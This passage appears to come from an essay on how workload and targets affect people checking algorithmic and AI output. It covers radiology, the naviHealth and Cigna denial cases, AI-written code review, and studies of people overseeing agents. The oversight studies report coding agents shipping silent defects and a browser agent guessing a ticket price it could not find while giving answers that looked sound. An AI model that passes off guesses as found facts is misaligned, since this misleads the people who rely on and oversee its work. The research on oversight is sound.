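The significance test treats the 120 readings as independent, although they came from only five people. Four of the five missed more when they hurried, which is about as likely by chance as getting at least four heads in five coin tosses (19%). The scans may also have been unusually hard, since the radiologists made major misses in 10% of cases at their normal speed. In the 2015 interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals with a more typical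 mix of cases.

Other small studies have found different results. Whitaker and Cox's *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy* describes an earlier experiment in which 14 radiologists read batches of images at different speeds. Nearly all of them coped with half their usual time, and they raised fewer false alarms. But like the Indianapolis screeners, they said they couldn't have kept up that pace.

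Whitaker and Cox gave 21 student radiographers 15 seconds, 30 seconds or unlimited time to judge each X-ray of a limb or pelvis. Average accuracy unexpectedly fell as the time allowed increased, from 83% to 78% to 75%, but the differences were not significant. With seven students in each group, one weak student could have lowered a group's average considerably. Classmates leaving early may also have disturbed the students with unlimited time.

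A third approach is to look back at reports that turned out to contain errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* covers a study in which radiologists had spent an average of 25.8 minutes on CT reports with errors and 25.0 minutes on comparable reports without errors. Haste may still have contributed to the errors. Difficult scans take longer and also lead to more errors, so a radiologist who spent 26 minutes on a scan that needed 35 would look slow in the data.

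### Busy shifts

Larger studies have compared errors with the number of scans a radiologist read in a shift. *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* (Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues, 2018) covered 2,922,377 examinations at a teleradiology practice, where radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. Quality checks found 4,294 major discrepancies, a rate of 0.15%. Shifts with a major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

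As with the medication orders in Houston, bigger shifts contain more errors even when every scan carries the same risk, so this finding is weaker evidence against high volumes than it looks. If volume had no effect on that risk, the average size of a shift with an error would be the overall mean plus the variance divided by the mean. With the published mean of 67.6 and standard deviation of 60.24, that is 67.6 + 60.24² ÷ 67.6, or about 121 examinations, close to the observed 119.

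The timing of the errors is more persuasive. They peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours, even though short shifts had ended by then. A rush of scans late in the shift could produce the same pattern. But the review *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of trainees that compared error rates per scan and also found higher rates at the end of long shifts. Major discrepancies appeared in 2% of reports from the last two hours and 1% of earlier ones.

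In *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) counted errors per 1,000 scans, using seven years of CT and MR scans from one American academic hospital. Reviews by the radiologists' colleagues and corrected reports had revealed 643 errors in reading these scans.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|
| 24 or fewer | 1.59 |
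| 25–66 | 2.44 |
| 67–90 | 3.03 |
| 91 or more | 2.07 |

The last figure comes from few shifts and is not reliably different from the first. When the researchers grouped the shifts differently, those with 19 scans or fewer had the lowest rate, at 1.34. They describe the rate for 67 to 90 scans as 226% higher, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126% higher. They also say that limiting shifts to 19 scans could cut errors by 57%, but going from the overall rate of 2.36 to 1.34 would be a cut of 43%.

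Even the corrected numbers may be too high, because the researchers searched for the cut-offs that separated the groups most clearly. They also didn't adjust for the length of the shift, so the errors on busy shifts may be due to long, tiring hours. One bias probably runs the other way. Radiologists get through more scans when many of them are simple, and simple scans should produce fewer errors, so the true effect of volume could be larger than it looks.

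The study is the best of this group, and its results make it likely that radiologists miss more on CT and MR scans when they read many of them. It is weaker evidence for where to set a workload cap. Ivanovic and colleagues recommend 19 to 26 scans per shift, which is two or three an hour over nine hours. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists recommends at most six CT or MR scans an hour, or two if they are complex, and its Japanese counterpart recommends at most four. The American College of Radiology has issued no such guideline.

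### Wrong advice

AI could reduce the harm from haste by catching what hurried radiologists overlook, provided they can also tell when the AI is wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists in Munich read 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst), with and without AI. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there.

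Without AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgments about these spots. When they saw the AI's false alarms, the number fell to 7. For the three most experienced, it stayed at 19. With AI, the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136, and the share of aneurysms found rose from 88% to 97%. The tool helped overall, at least on scans chosen to test false alarms. Errors of omission could be a bigger problem with a tool like this, because many of the radiologists trusted that its makers had tuned it to miss very little.

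*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) also covers missed cancers. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after a first reading by either AI or another radiologist, and could see the marks from that reading. They were about twice as likely to reverse a wrong reading by the AI as a wrong one by a colleague. They were also more likely to correct mistakes when they knew whether the AI or a radiologist had made the first reading. The research team included someone from Hera-MI, the company that makes the AI.

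The second readers were better at removing false alarms than at finding missed cancers. Across AI and human first readings, they cleared 193 of 394 false alarms but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had correctly marked, so the number of missed cancers fell only from 52 to 45. Suspicion of the AI did little for patients whom the first reader had wrongly cleared, because a missed cancer has no mark on the screen for the second reader to question.

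Neither group of radiologists had a time limit. The nearest evidence on time pressure is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. When the pathologists revised their earlier estimates, they gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own, though those with more experience relied on it less. They also relied on the AI more under a time limit. Radiologists under a quota might do the same, which would help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. The least experienced radiologists would probably be hurt most.

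### What happens to the saved time

AI frees less of radiologists' time than a 44% cut in readings suggests. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated the effect of replacing one of the two readers in Norway's national programme with AI. The median reading there takes 25 seconds. Even at a minute per reading, reading screening mammograms would take up only 9% of breast radiologists' working time, so halving it would free 4.5%. They spend most of their time on other work, such as examining women with symptoms.

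Extra recalls can use up that time, because each takes a radiologist about an hour. By Hovda and colleagues' figures, AI would save 3.3 years of work annually across the country. If the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.9%, the extra assessments would cancel that saving. If each reading took 41 seconds, the measured average, instead of a minute, a rise to about 4.3% would cancel it. In MASAI, the AI group had 44 more recalls at the interim stage, or about 44 hours of extra work at the Norwegian rate, far less than the roughly 740 hours of reading saved.

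What happens to the remaining time depends mostly on how many women a programme has to screen and how many radiologists it keeps. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, notes that guidelines now also recommend screening for women in their forties and early seventies, and that programmes already lack radiologists. At MASAI's ratio of readings to women, the same staff could screen about 80% more women without reading faster. A higher caseload need not reduce the care each case gets, as long as the time for each reading stays the same.

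How AI sorting affects radiologists' reading will depend on how the employer counts the work. An earlier edition of the European guidelines recommended 60 examinations an hour, the great majority of them normal. With AI sorting, a radiologist assigned to the examinations with a risk score of 10 would find a cancer in about one of every 14. Under a single hourly target, that radiologist would fall behind by examining suspicious images properly, and colleagues reading low-risk images would appear more productive. Separate time allowances for each level of risk would avoid this, much as American smear laboratories count a full manual review as more work than a look at selected fields. A programme could set these allowances by timing readings at each risk score and checking the interval cancers that follow.

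## Health insurers: reviewers measured against an algorithm

Pharmacies and smear laboratories measured how fast their checkers worked. The company naviHealth, which reviews nursing-home stays for American health insurers, also measured how closely its staff kept to an algorithm's estimates, a target they could miss even if they worked quickly.

### How an insurer stops paying for a stay

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and disabled people, lets private insurers provide its benefits through plans called Medicare Advantage. A patient may need weeks of nursing home care after leaving hospital. Medicare covers the stay if the patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day and can't practically get it elsewhere. The insurer, or a contractor such as naviHealth, checks whether the patient qualifies before admission (prior authorisation) and again during the stay (continued-stay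 review).

UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance arm is the largest in Medicare Advantage, bought naviHealth in 2020. Managers described the review process in sworn declarations filed with UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stays. They can approve more days of care but can't deny them. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still qualifies, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, physicians who decide whether to end coverage.

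The coordinators use an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, physical function and living situation with those of 6 million earlier patients. Casey Ross and Bob Herman described it this way in a 2023 investigation for the health news outlet STAT, available on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. UnitedHealth says the tool helps families and nursing homes plan for the patient's discharge. It also helps coordinators choose the dates of their reviews, so it can affect when somebody asks whether payment should stop.

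The estimate is based on what happened to other people, so a clinician has to check it against the patient's own circumstances, such as catching pneumonia in the second week or living alone up a flight of stairs. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge ruled that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy. UnitedHealthcare also promises in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and physicians will make the decisions.

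Coordinators and medical directors therefore both check the algorithm's estimates. An error is an estimate that would end payment for a patient who still qualifies. If neither catches it, the insurer wrongly denies payment, and the patient must appeal, pay or leave.

### From 3% to 1%

A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". But confidential documents that Ross and Herman obtained show a 2022 goal of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected. One care coordinator's goals for 2023 included a variance of less than 1%. The company calculated the variance across all of a coordinator's patients, so if the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, meeting the 2023 goal meant keeping their combined stays under 101 days.

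This leaves a little room for one patient to stay longer if others leave early. A case manager interviewed by STAT had 27 patients, and had recently had 40. If each of the 27 had a predicted stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and the 1% target would allow fewer than five extra days among them. An association of nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days who needed intravenous medicine for another 16 days. Covering that patient's treatment would take more than three times the allowance.

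Chance would also strongly affect one person's figures. Suppose the estimates are right on average, and actual stays vary around them with a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). A case manager with 27 such patients would exceed the 1% limit about 46% of the time, even without extending anyone's stay unnecessarily. The target makes more sense for a whole company, and a naviHealth spokesperson said it was based on company-wide data. But the 2023 document listed it among an individual's goals.

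The change from 3% to 1% may have tightened the target less than it seems, because the 2023 figure included "short stays", in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. If a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days went back to hospital after three, the case manager could apparently use the remaining 14 days on other patients and still meet the target.

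Managers tracked adherence closely. A presentation to staff gave monthly results against the 1% target, along with the number of patients case managers handled per day and the share they spoke to in person. Case managers also had to log their conversations about the predicted discharge date, and managers audited the logs.

### What happened to people who departed from the estimates

Former employees told Ross and Herman that anyone who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Staff who repeatedly sought longer stays said managers questioned whether they needed retraining. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. She blamed the late filing on her caseload. Her case therefore doesn't show whether someone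 would be fired for missing the length-of-stay target alone.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), filed in a lawsuit by patients and their families, alleges that UnitedHealth does not let employees deviate from the algorithm and disciplines or fires those who do. No court has ruled on the allegation.

UnitedHealth told STAT that claims that naviHealth gave staff incentives to use a tool to deny care "are false". The naviHealth spokesperson acknowledged the 1% target but called it one of several measures. The spokesperson said that if case managers missed it, supervisors looked into the reasons and did not judge anyone on that number alone. The claims that staff were punished come from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

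UnitedHealth argued in court that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because only medical directors can deny care. But a coordinator who approves more days adds to the variance, and one who refers the case sends it to a medical director, who can end coverage. A target for coordinators could therefore increase denials even if the medical directors had none. The former employees also described less freedom than the sworn declarations do, saying that they had to request extensions and that the company refused most of these requests.

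There is less evidence about how carefully the physicians checked. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, and a supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of the complaint and that it trained physicians to read the whole file.

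UnitedHealth says its medical directors don't rely on nH Predict when they deny care. In 2019, however, a naviHealth medical director cited the algorithm's estimate of 16.6 days in asserting that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, no longer qualified for care. Her insurer stopped paying on day 17. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative" and found that she was owed thousands of dollars. The case involved another insurer and predates UnitedHealth's purchase of naviHealth, and citing the estimate doesn't prove that the director relied on it. UnitedHealth acknowledges in its declarations that, until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred prior-authorisation requests to a medical director.

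### Agreement compared with speed

Catching an error takes time, which makes a speed target harder to meet. Under an agreement target, rejecting the AI's output counts against the checker, however quickly they do it. More time or fewer cases would help checkers meet a speed target, but might make an agreement target harder to meet, because they would find more errors.

If the employer in the earlier example let the checker reject no more than 1% of the 10,000 items, a perfect checker would reject the 100 wrong ones and just meet the limit. If the system got worse and produced 300 errors, the same checker would have to approve 200 of them to stay within the limit. naviHealth counted extra days instead of rejected cases, but the incentive is similar. By STAT's account of the calculation, ending a stay too early would not count against a coordinator.

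Agreement targets can still reduce errors if the system is more accurate than the people checking it. In the pill-check calculation, pharmacists would have missed fewer misfills by following every warning. The argument for controlling nursing-home stays was similar. Nursing homes had long profited by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people would rather recover at home. Coordinators who extend stays out of sympathy also make mistakes.

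naviHealth had published no study of nH Predict's accuracy when STAT investigated, and the length of past stays is a poor measure of medical need. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias, pointed out that it also depends on family support and on what patients can afford. The target also makes the estimates harder to test, because if staff end coverage on the predicted date, actual stays will match the predictions whether or not patients were ready to leave.

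### A second per denial

Cigna, another large insurer, uses an algorithm called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") to flag claims where the test or treatment isn't one the company accepts for the patient's diagnosis. Doctors then sign off on the denials in batches, according to former employees quoted in Consumer Action's *How Cigna saves millions when its doctors reject claims without reading them* (2023). The claims are typically for a few hundred dollars each.

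The allegations come from an investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for the news organisation ProPublica. Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims through the system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month, according to internal records quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* reports that a former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims. Many states require a doctor to review the patient's file before such a denial.

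At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At a minute each, they would take 5,000 hours, the full-time work of about 15 doctors over the two months. The pharmacists in the Michigan trial needed more than five seconds to compare two photographs of a pill, so 1.2 seconds can't be enough to read a medical file. If the figure is right, the doctors signed the denials with very little checking.

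Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and called it "incorrect" to say that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. Cigna has not admitted the reported speed, and no court has made a finding about it.

ProPublica's figures don't show that Cigna required doctors to work this fast. The doctors may have hurried because they trusted the software, because the sums were small or because the system made batch approval easy. The figures also don't show how many denials were wrong. If the matching rule was accurate, even careful doctors might have reversed few of them.

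### What appeals can't show

The plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company knows its model "has a 90% error rate" (quoted in Mealey's, *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI*, 2026). According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, they argue that reversals on appeal make it obvious that the algorithm wrongly denies coverage. In their 2026 motion, they say that appeals reversed more than 80% of prior-authorisation denials.

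A reversal rate covers only the people who appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, 20 patients appeal and 16 of them win. The reversal rate is 80%. Assume that every appeal reaches the right answer. If all 980 people who didn't appeal had been rightly denied, only 1.6% of denials would be wrong. If all of them had been wrongly denied, 99.6% would be wrong. The same reversal rate fits very different insurers:

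| Wrong denials out of 1,000 | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 of 100 (16%) | 4 of 900 (0.4%) | 80% |
| 500 | 16 of 500 (3.2%) | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 80% |
| 800 | 16 of 800 (2%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 80% |

The reversal rate equals the error rate only if wrongly and rightly denied patients are equally likely to appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would put the error rate below 80%. But very ill patients may have the strongest cases and be the least able to pursue them. The chief operating officer of a hospice told STAT that "the appeal outlasts the beneficiary". Former employees said Cigna knew that many patients denied through PxDx would pay a small bill rather than appeal.

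Appeals are also sometimes decided wrongly. Dolores Millam, who had broken her leg, lost her first two appeals against UnitedHealthcare before a judge ordered it to pay for her whole nursing home stay. Anyone who counted errors only through the second appeal would have recorded her denial as correct. A reversal also doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake, since the nursing home may have sent in new records.

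The plaintiffs' 80% is also unsuitable for judging the agreement target because it covers prior authorisation, which is decided before a stay begins. The 3% and 1% targets concerned how long patients stayed once admitted.

### The lawsuits in late 2026

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its promise that clinicians would make the decisions.

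In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the company to produce care coordinators' and medical directors' performance and disciplinary records going back to November 2017. It found the records "directly relevant" but did not yet decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth says the suit "has no merit", Healthcare Dive reported.

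In May, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August the two sides argued over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence about damages, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The judge allowed the defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026). The court had still not ruled on the main question.

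The Cigna case in California is also undecided. In the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), the plaintiffs allege that doctors used PxDx to deny thousands of claims without meaningful review. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna calls the suit "baseless" and says only a small subset of services go through PxDx. The judge agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. Two named plaintiffs remained after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. Another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), from later that month, records that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages and that its witnesses would also testify for a similar case in Connecticut.

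The federal Medicare agency told STAT in 2023 that it was looking into the allegations about naviHealth. No regulator appears to have published a finding on whether nH Predict or PxDx caused wrongful denials. Federal inspectors found that Medicare Advantage insurers repeatedly went beyond Medicare's rules when denying care in 2019, but that finding covers the industry, not a particular algorithm.

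### Measuring wrongful denials

naviHealth comes closer to the full arrangement than the pharmacies, laboratories or hospitals. Software produced an estimate, people were supposed to check it, and managers tracked those people against a target while their caseloads grew. What is missing is a count of the errors they let through.

This case also differs from most of the others because the employer can gain from a mistake. An insurer saves money when it wrongly ends a patient's stay, while a pharmacy gains little when a patient gets the wrong pill. naviHealth's results may therefore be weak evidence about employers who want their checkers to catch errors.

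A Senate report from October 2024 provides the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. According to the plaintiffs' motion, it found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. Some of the extra denials may have been correct. The figure covers post-hospital care generally, but the court accepted that UnitedHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals. The data also end before the 1% target began.

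In a better test, independent clinicians would reread a random sample of files, including denials that nobody appealed, without seeing the algorithm's estimate or the original decision. About 200 denials from 2022 and 200 from 2023 would be enough to distinguish a 10% rate of wrongful denials from a 20% rate. Researchers would also need the number of patients reviewed each year, because wrongful denials could double while their share of all denials stayed the same.

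Researchers could separate the target's effect from that of other changes by comparing similar patients whose coordinators were under or over the target's limit at the time. If the target increased wrongful denials, they should have been more common among patients whose coordinators had already exceeded the limit. The comparison would require data on each coordinator's running variance and caseload, the predicted and actual stays, and the recommendations sent to physicians.

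Some of these records may come out in the lawsuit. UnitedHealth says it offered the plaintiffs a random sample of patient files, and the court has ordered it to hand over the coordinators' performance records. But the remaining claims concern who made the decisions, so the court may never need to establish how many decisions were wrong.

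## Software teams: more AI-written code for people to review

naviHealth set targets for the people who checked an algorithm's estimates. A software company instead set a target for the programmers whose work needed checking, and their colleagues had to review the extra code.

A programmer who wants to change a program usually edits a copy of the code, then asks colleagues to accept the edits by opening a pull request. Automated tests run the edited program on sample inputs. In code review, another programmer reads the edits, comments on any problems, and approves or rejects the pull request. The author can then merge the approved edits into the shared code.

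AI tools can now write an entire code change, so the programmer who asked for it has to check it before the reviewer does. One developer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said AI had made the job harder, because they were accountable for the code and had to "look through the result line by line".

### A goal of twice the output

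*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells business software and puts no limit on its programmers' use of AI. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

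The company reached the goal in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. Pull requests also got longer, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues estimate that using AI raised a developer's output about 1.5 times. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase was due to AI, because AI reached everyone at once.

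The goal worked like a throughput quota for writing code. He and colleagues describe no target for reviewing code and no scores for reviewers, so the case is evidence more about workload and AI help than about monitoring. But the reviewers were programmers too, and time spent reading a colleague's code added nothing to their own count. Approving it quickly added one to the colleague's count.

### Who read the extra code

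The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Applying those shares to the growth in volume gives roughly this picture:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
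|---|---|---|
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Human reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, with the share of pull requests that got an automated review rising from about 19% to 84%.

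He and colleagues say the load per reviewer doubled, which matches the result of dividing all pull requests by all reviewers. But almost a third of pull requests no longer got a human review, so the number the average reviewer handled probably rose by closer to 60%. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Economists who model congested queues would expect some skimming, though an approval without comment doesn't prove it, because a good change may need no comment.

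Reviews did not get faster, and the company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful human review. Late in the period, it also let AI approve some changes. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, and they drew about 9% more human comments. The time to merge includes hours when the request sat waiting, so it doesn't show how long anybody spent reading. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a human comment took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 at the peak and 73 in 2026.

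Other programmers also leave much AI-written code unreviewed. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their sample from the code-sharing site GitHub had no recorded review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests in open-source AI projects, but less than 30% of those from people who run many agents at once. Only about 50% of those people's pull requests were reviewed by humans before such agents existed, so part of the gap reflects who they are.

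### What a revert rate counts

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, declined slightly as a share of the company's pull requests after AI use spread. If reviewers had begun approving many changes that immediately broke the product, that share should have jumped.

But He and colleagues measured the share of pull requests that were themselves reverts, which differs from the share that were later reverted because a revert comes after the change it undoes and the company was growing fast. If volume rose steadily by about 9% a month and faults took two months to find, April's reverts would undo changes from February, when there were fewer. The share of changes that eventually needed reverting could then rise by 18% without any rise in the measured share. With a delay of eight months, it could double.

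Developers can take months to revert faulty code. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (2018) reports a median of 60 days before developers reverted a faulty hand-written patch, and 250 days for one kind of patch made with software tools. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI authorship rose most steeply after November 2025, so the data cover less than five months after many of the AI-written changes and would miss any faults found later.

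Reverts are also a noisy sign of defects. Developers may revert working code because plans changed, or fix a faulty change without reverting it. *ReDef* (2025) collected 6,257 reverted changes as candidate defects and discarded about half, mostly because developers hadn't explained the reverts clearly enough.

He and colleagues therefore also looked for bug fixes soon after each merge. Within seven days, the developer who submitted an AI-written change was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a fix in the same part of the codebase, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers seem to have been busier in general. The test misses faults that someone else repaired or that took more than two weeks to appear.

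The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, a developer's bug fixes had grown by a factor of 2.6 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8. That would raise fixes from about 14% of pull requests to 20%. AI may have made it easier to clear a backlog of old bugs, and its tidier titles make fixes easier to recognise, or the new code may have contained more bugs. The researchers had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they can't say which.

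### People checking an agent's work

Controlled experiments can count misses directly, because the researchers know where the errors are. Dissanayake and colleagues gave programmers six short tasks each and warned them that the automated tests covered only basic functions. The programmers missed 43 of 71 silent defects. One defect made a billing program ignore refunds, and 9 of the 12 people who encountered it fixed it. Another merged back-to-back class bookings into one, and only 1 of 12 fixed it.

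Programmers rarely missed defects because they hadn't checked at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the required tests. But they often reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work, which revealed nothing. In 35 cases they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and in five of those they didn't recognize what it meant.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%, although practice may explain part of the gain. Seeing a visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from six people. If this pattern holds up, reviewers may catch fewer silent defects when an agent is usually right.

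*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of an agent that uses a web browser and shows a detailed record of its steps, with screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology firm used the agent for several tasks, including comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers to the aquarium question were wrong. In six cases, the agent had guessed a child's ticket price that it couldn't find. Three of those six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

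The researchers then tried shorter summaries. People caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

For the third study, the team linked the checklist to the full record and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the new display for four and the old one for the other four. A timer turned red after five minutes. People took an average of 230 seconds to identify a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old, though chance could explain a difference of that size in such a small group. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old.

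The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so that small gain came from the correct answers. People rejected two of those with the old display and none with the new one. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. A manager who tracked speed and asked reviewers how sure they felt would conclude that checking had improved, though reviewers still missed 46% of the errors.

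### Why software can tolerate more misses

A code reviewer is less likely than a pharmacist to be the last person who can catch a mistake. A pharmacist who approves the wrong pill may have no second chance to stop the patient from swallowing it. In software, automated tests also check the change, other programmers may read the code when they next work on it, and the team can often restore the old version within minutes if something breaks. A missed bug in the colour of a button does almost no harm, so reading every such change carefully would waste reviewers' time.

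These protections are weakest against errors that cause no obvious failure. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, notes that a large organisation's tests may be incomplete or too slow to run in full on every change, and that passing tests may not check the behaviour that matters. Later readers don't catch everything either. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 problems introduced by AI-written changes, from untidy code to security flaws, and found that 22.7% were still in the code when the researchers checked, including some more than nine months old.

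Restoring old code also can't undo what the faulty code has already done, such as leaking customer records or sending a payment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to analyse 95 failed agent runs, and judged that returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough in only 35. Many of the failures came from a bad plan that the restored agent would have repeated. Those agents were mostly answering questions, so the proportion may not carry over to code changes.

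### Does the flat revert rate show that review still works?

When the company replaced tired human reviewers with AI and tripled its output, it may have lost little or nothing in quality. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites a finding that 54% to 56% of human code reviews missed bugs. AI reviewers may now do at least as well. In a test described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best one caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging, and 64.2% of those that people had found only afterwards. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that AI-written and human-written pull requests mostly introduced bugs at similar rates.

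Teams can revert faulty code only after somebody notices the fault. When fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults, just as busy pharmacies may report fewer of their mistakes. Security flaws are especially worrying because they can go unnoticed until an attacker finds them. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) found that reviewers on Google's Chromium OS project who had done more reviews were less likely to spot security flaws, perhaps because of fatigue or lack of time, though finding such flaws also takes special skills.

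The 2021 literature review also cites evidence that unreviewed changes were more than twice as likely to introduce bugs. If changes without human review are exactly twice as likely to do so, the rise in their share from 11% to 32% would increase the proportion of changes that introduce a bug by 19%. The older evidence may exaggerate the danger, since it predates today's AI reviewers and the unreviewed changes may have differed in other ways. But a two-month delay in finding faults could hide a rise of almost exactly this size. The data from He and colleagues are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is all they claim, but can't rule out a slower one.

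## Evidence from outside AI: patent examiners' hours and truck drivers' electronic logs

At the software company, AI use, output and reviewing habits all changed together, so we can't tell how much each one affected quality. Two natural experiments come closer to separating the effect of time from the effect of monitoring, because in each one a rule changed one part of people's work, though neither group was checking AI output. American patent examiners get fewer hours per application each time they are promoted a grade, while their employer keeps counting their output in the same way. American truck drivers had to install devices that record their driving time, while the legal limits on that time stayed the same.

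### Hours per application

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for up to 20 years. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decide whether to grant one. They search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to check whether the invention is new and would not have been obvious to someone in the field. Examiners miss an error when they grant an invalid patent and raise a false alarm when they refuse a valid application.

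The law presumes that an application is valid. An examiner who can't find and explain a reason to reject it must grant the patent, so running out of time should lead mainly to wrongly granted patents. Approving an application also takes less time than writing even a weak rejection.

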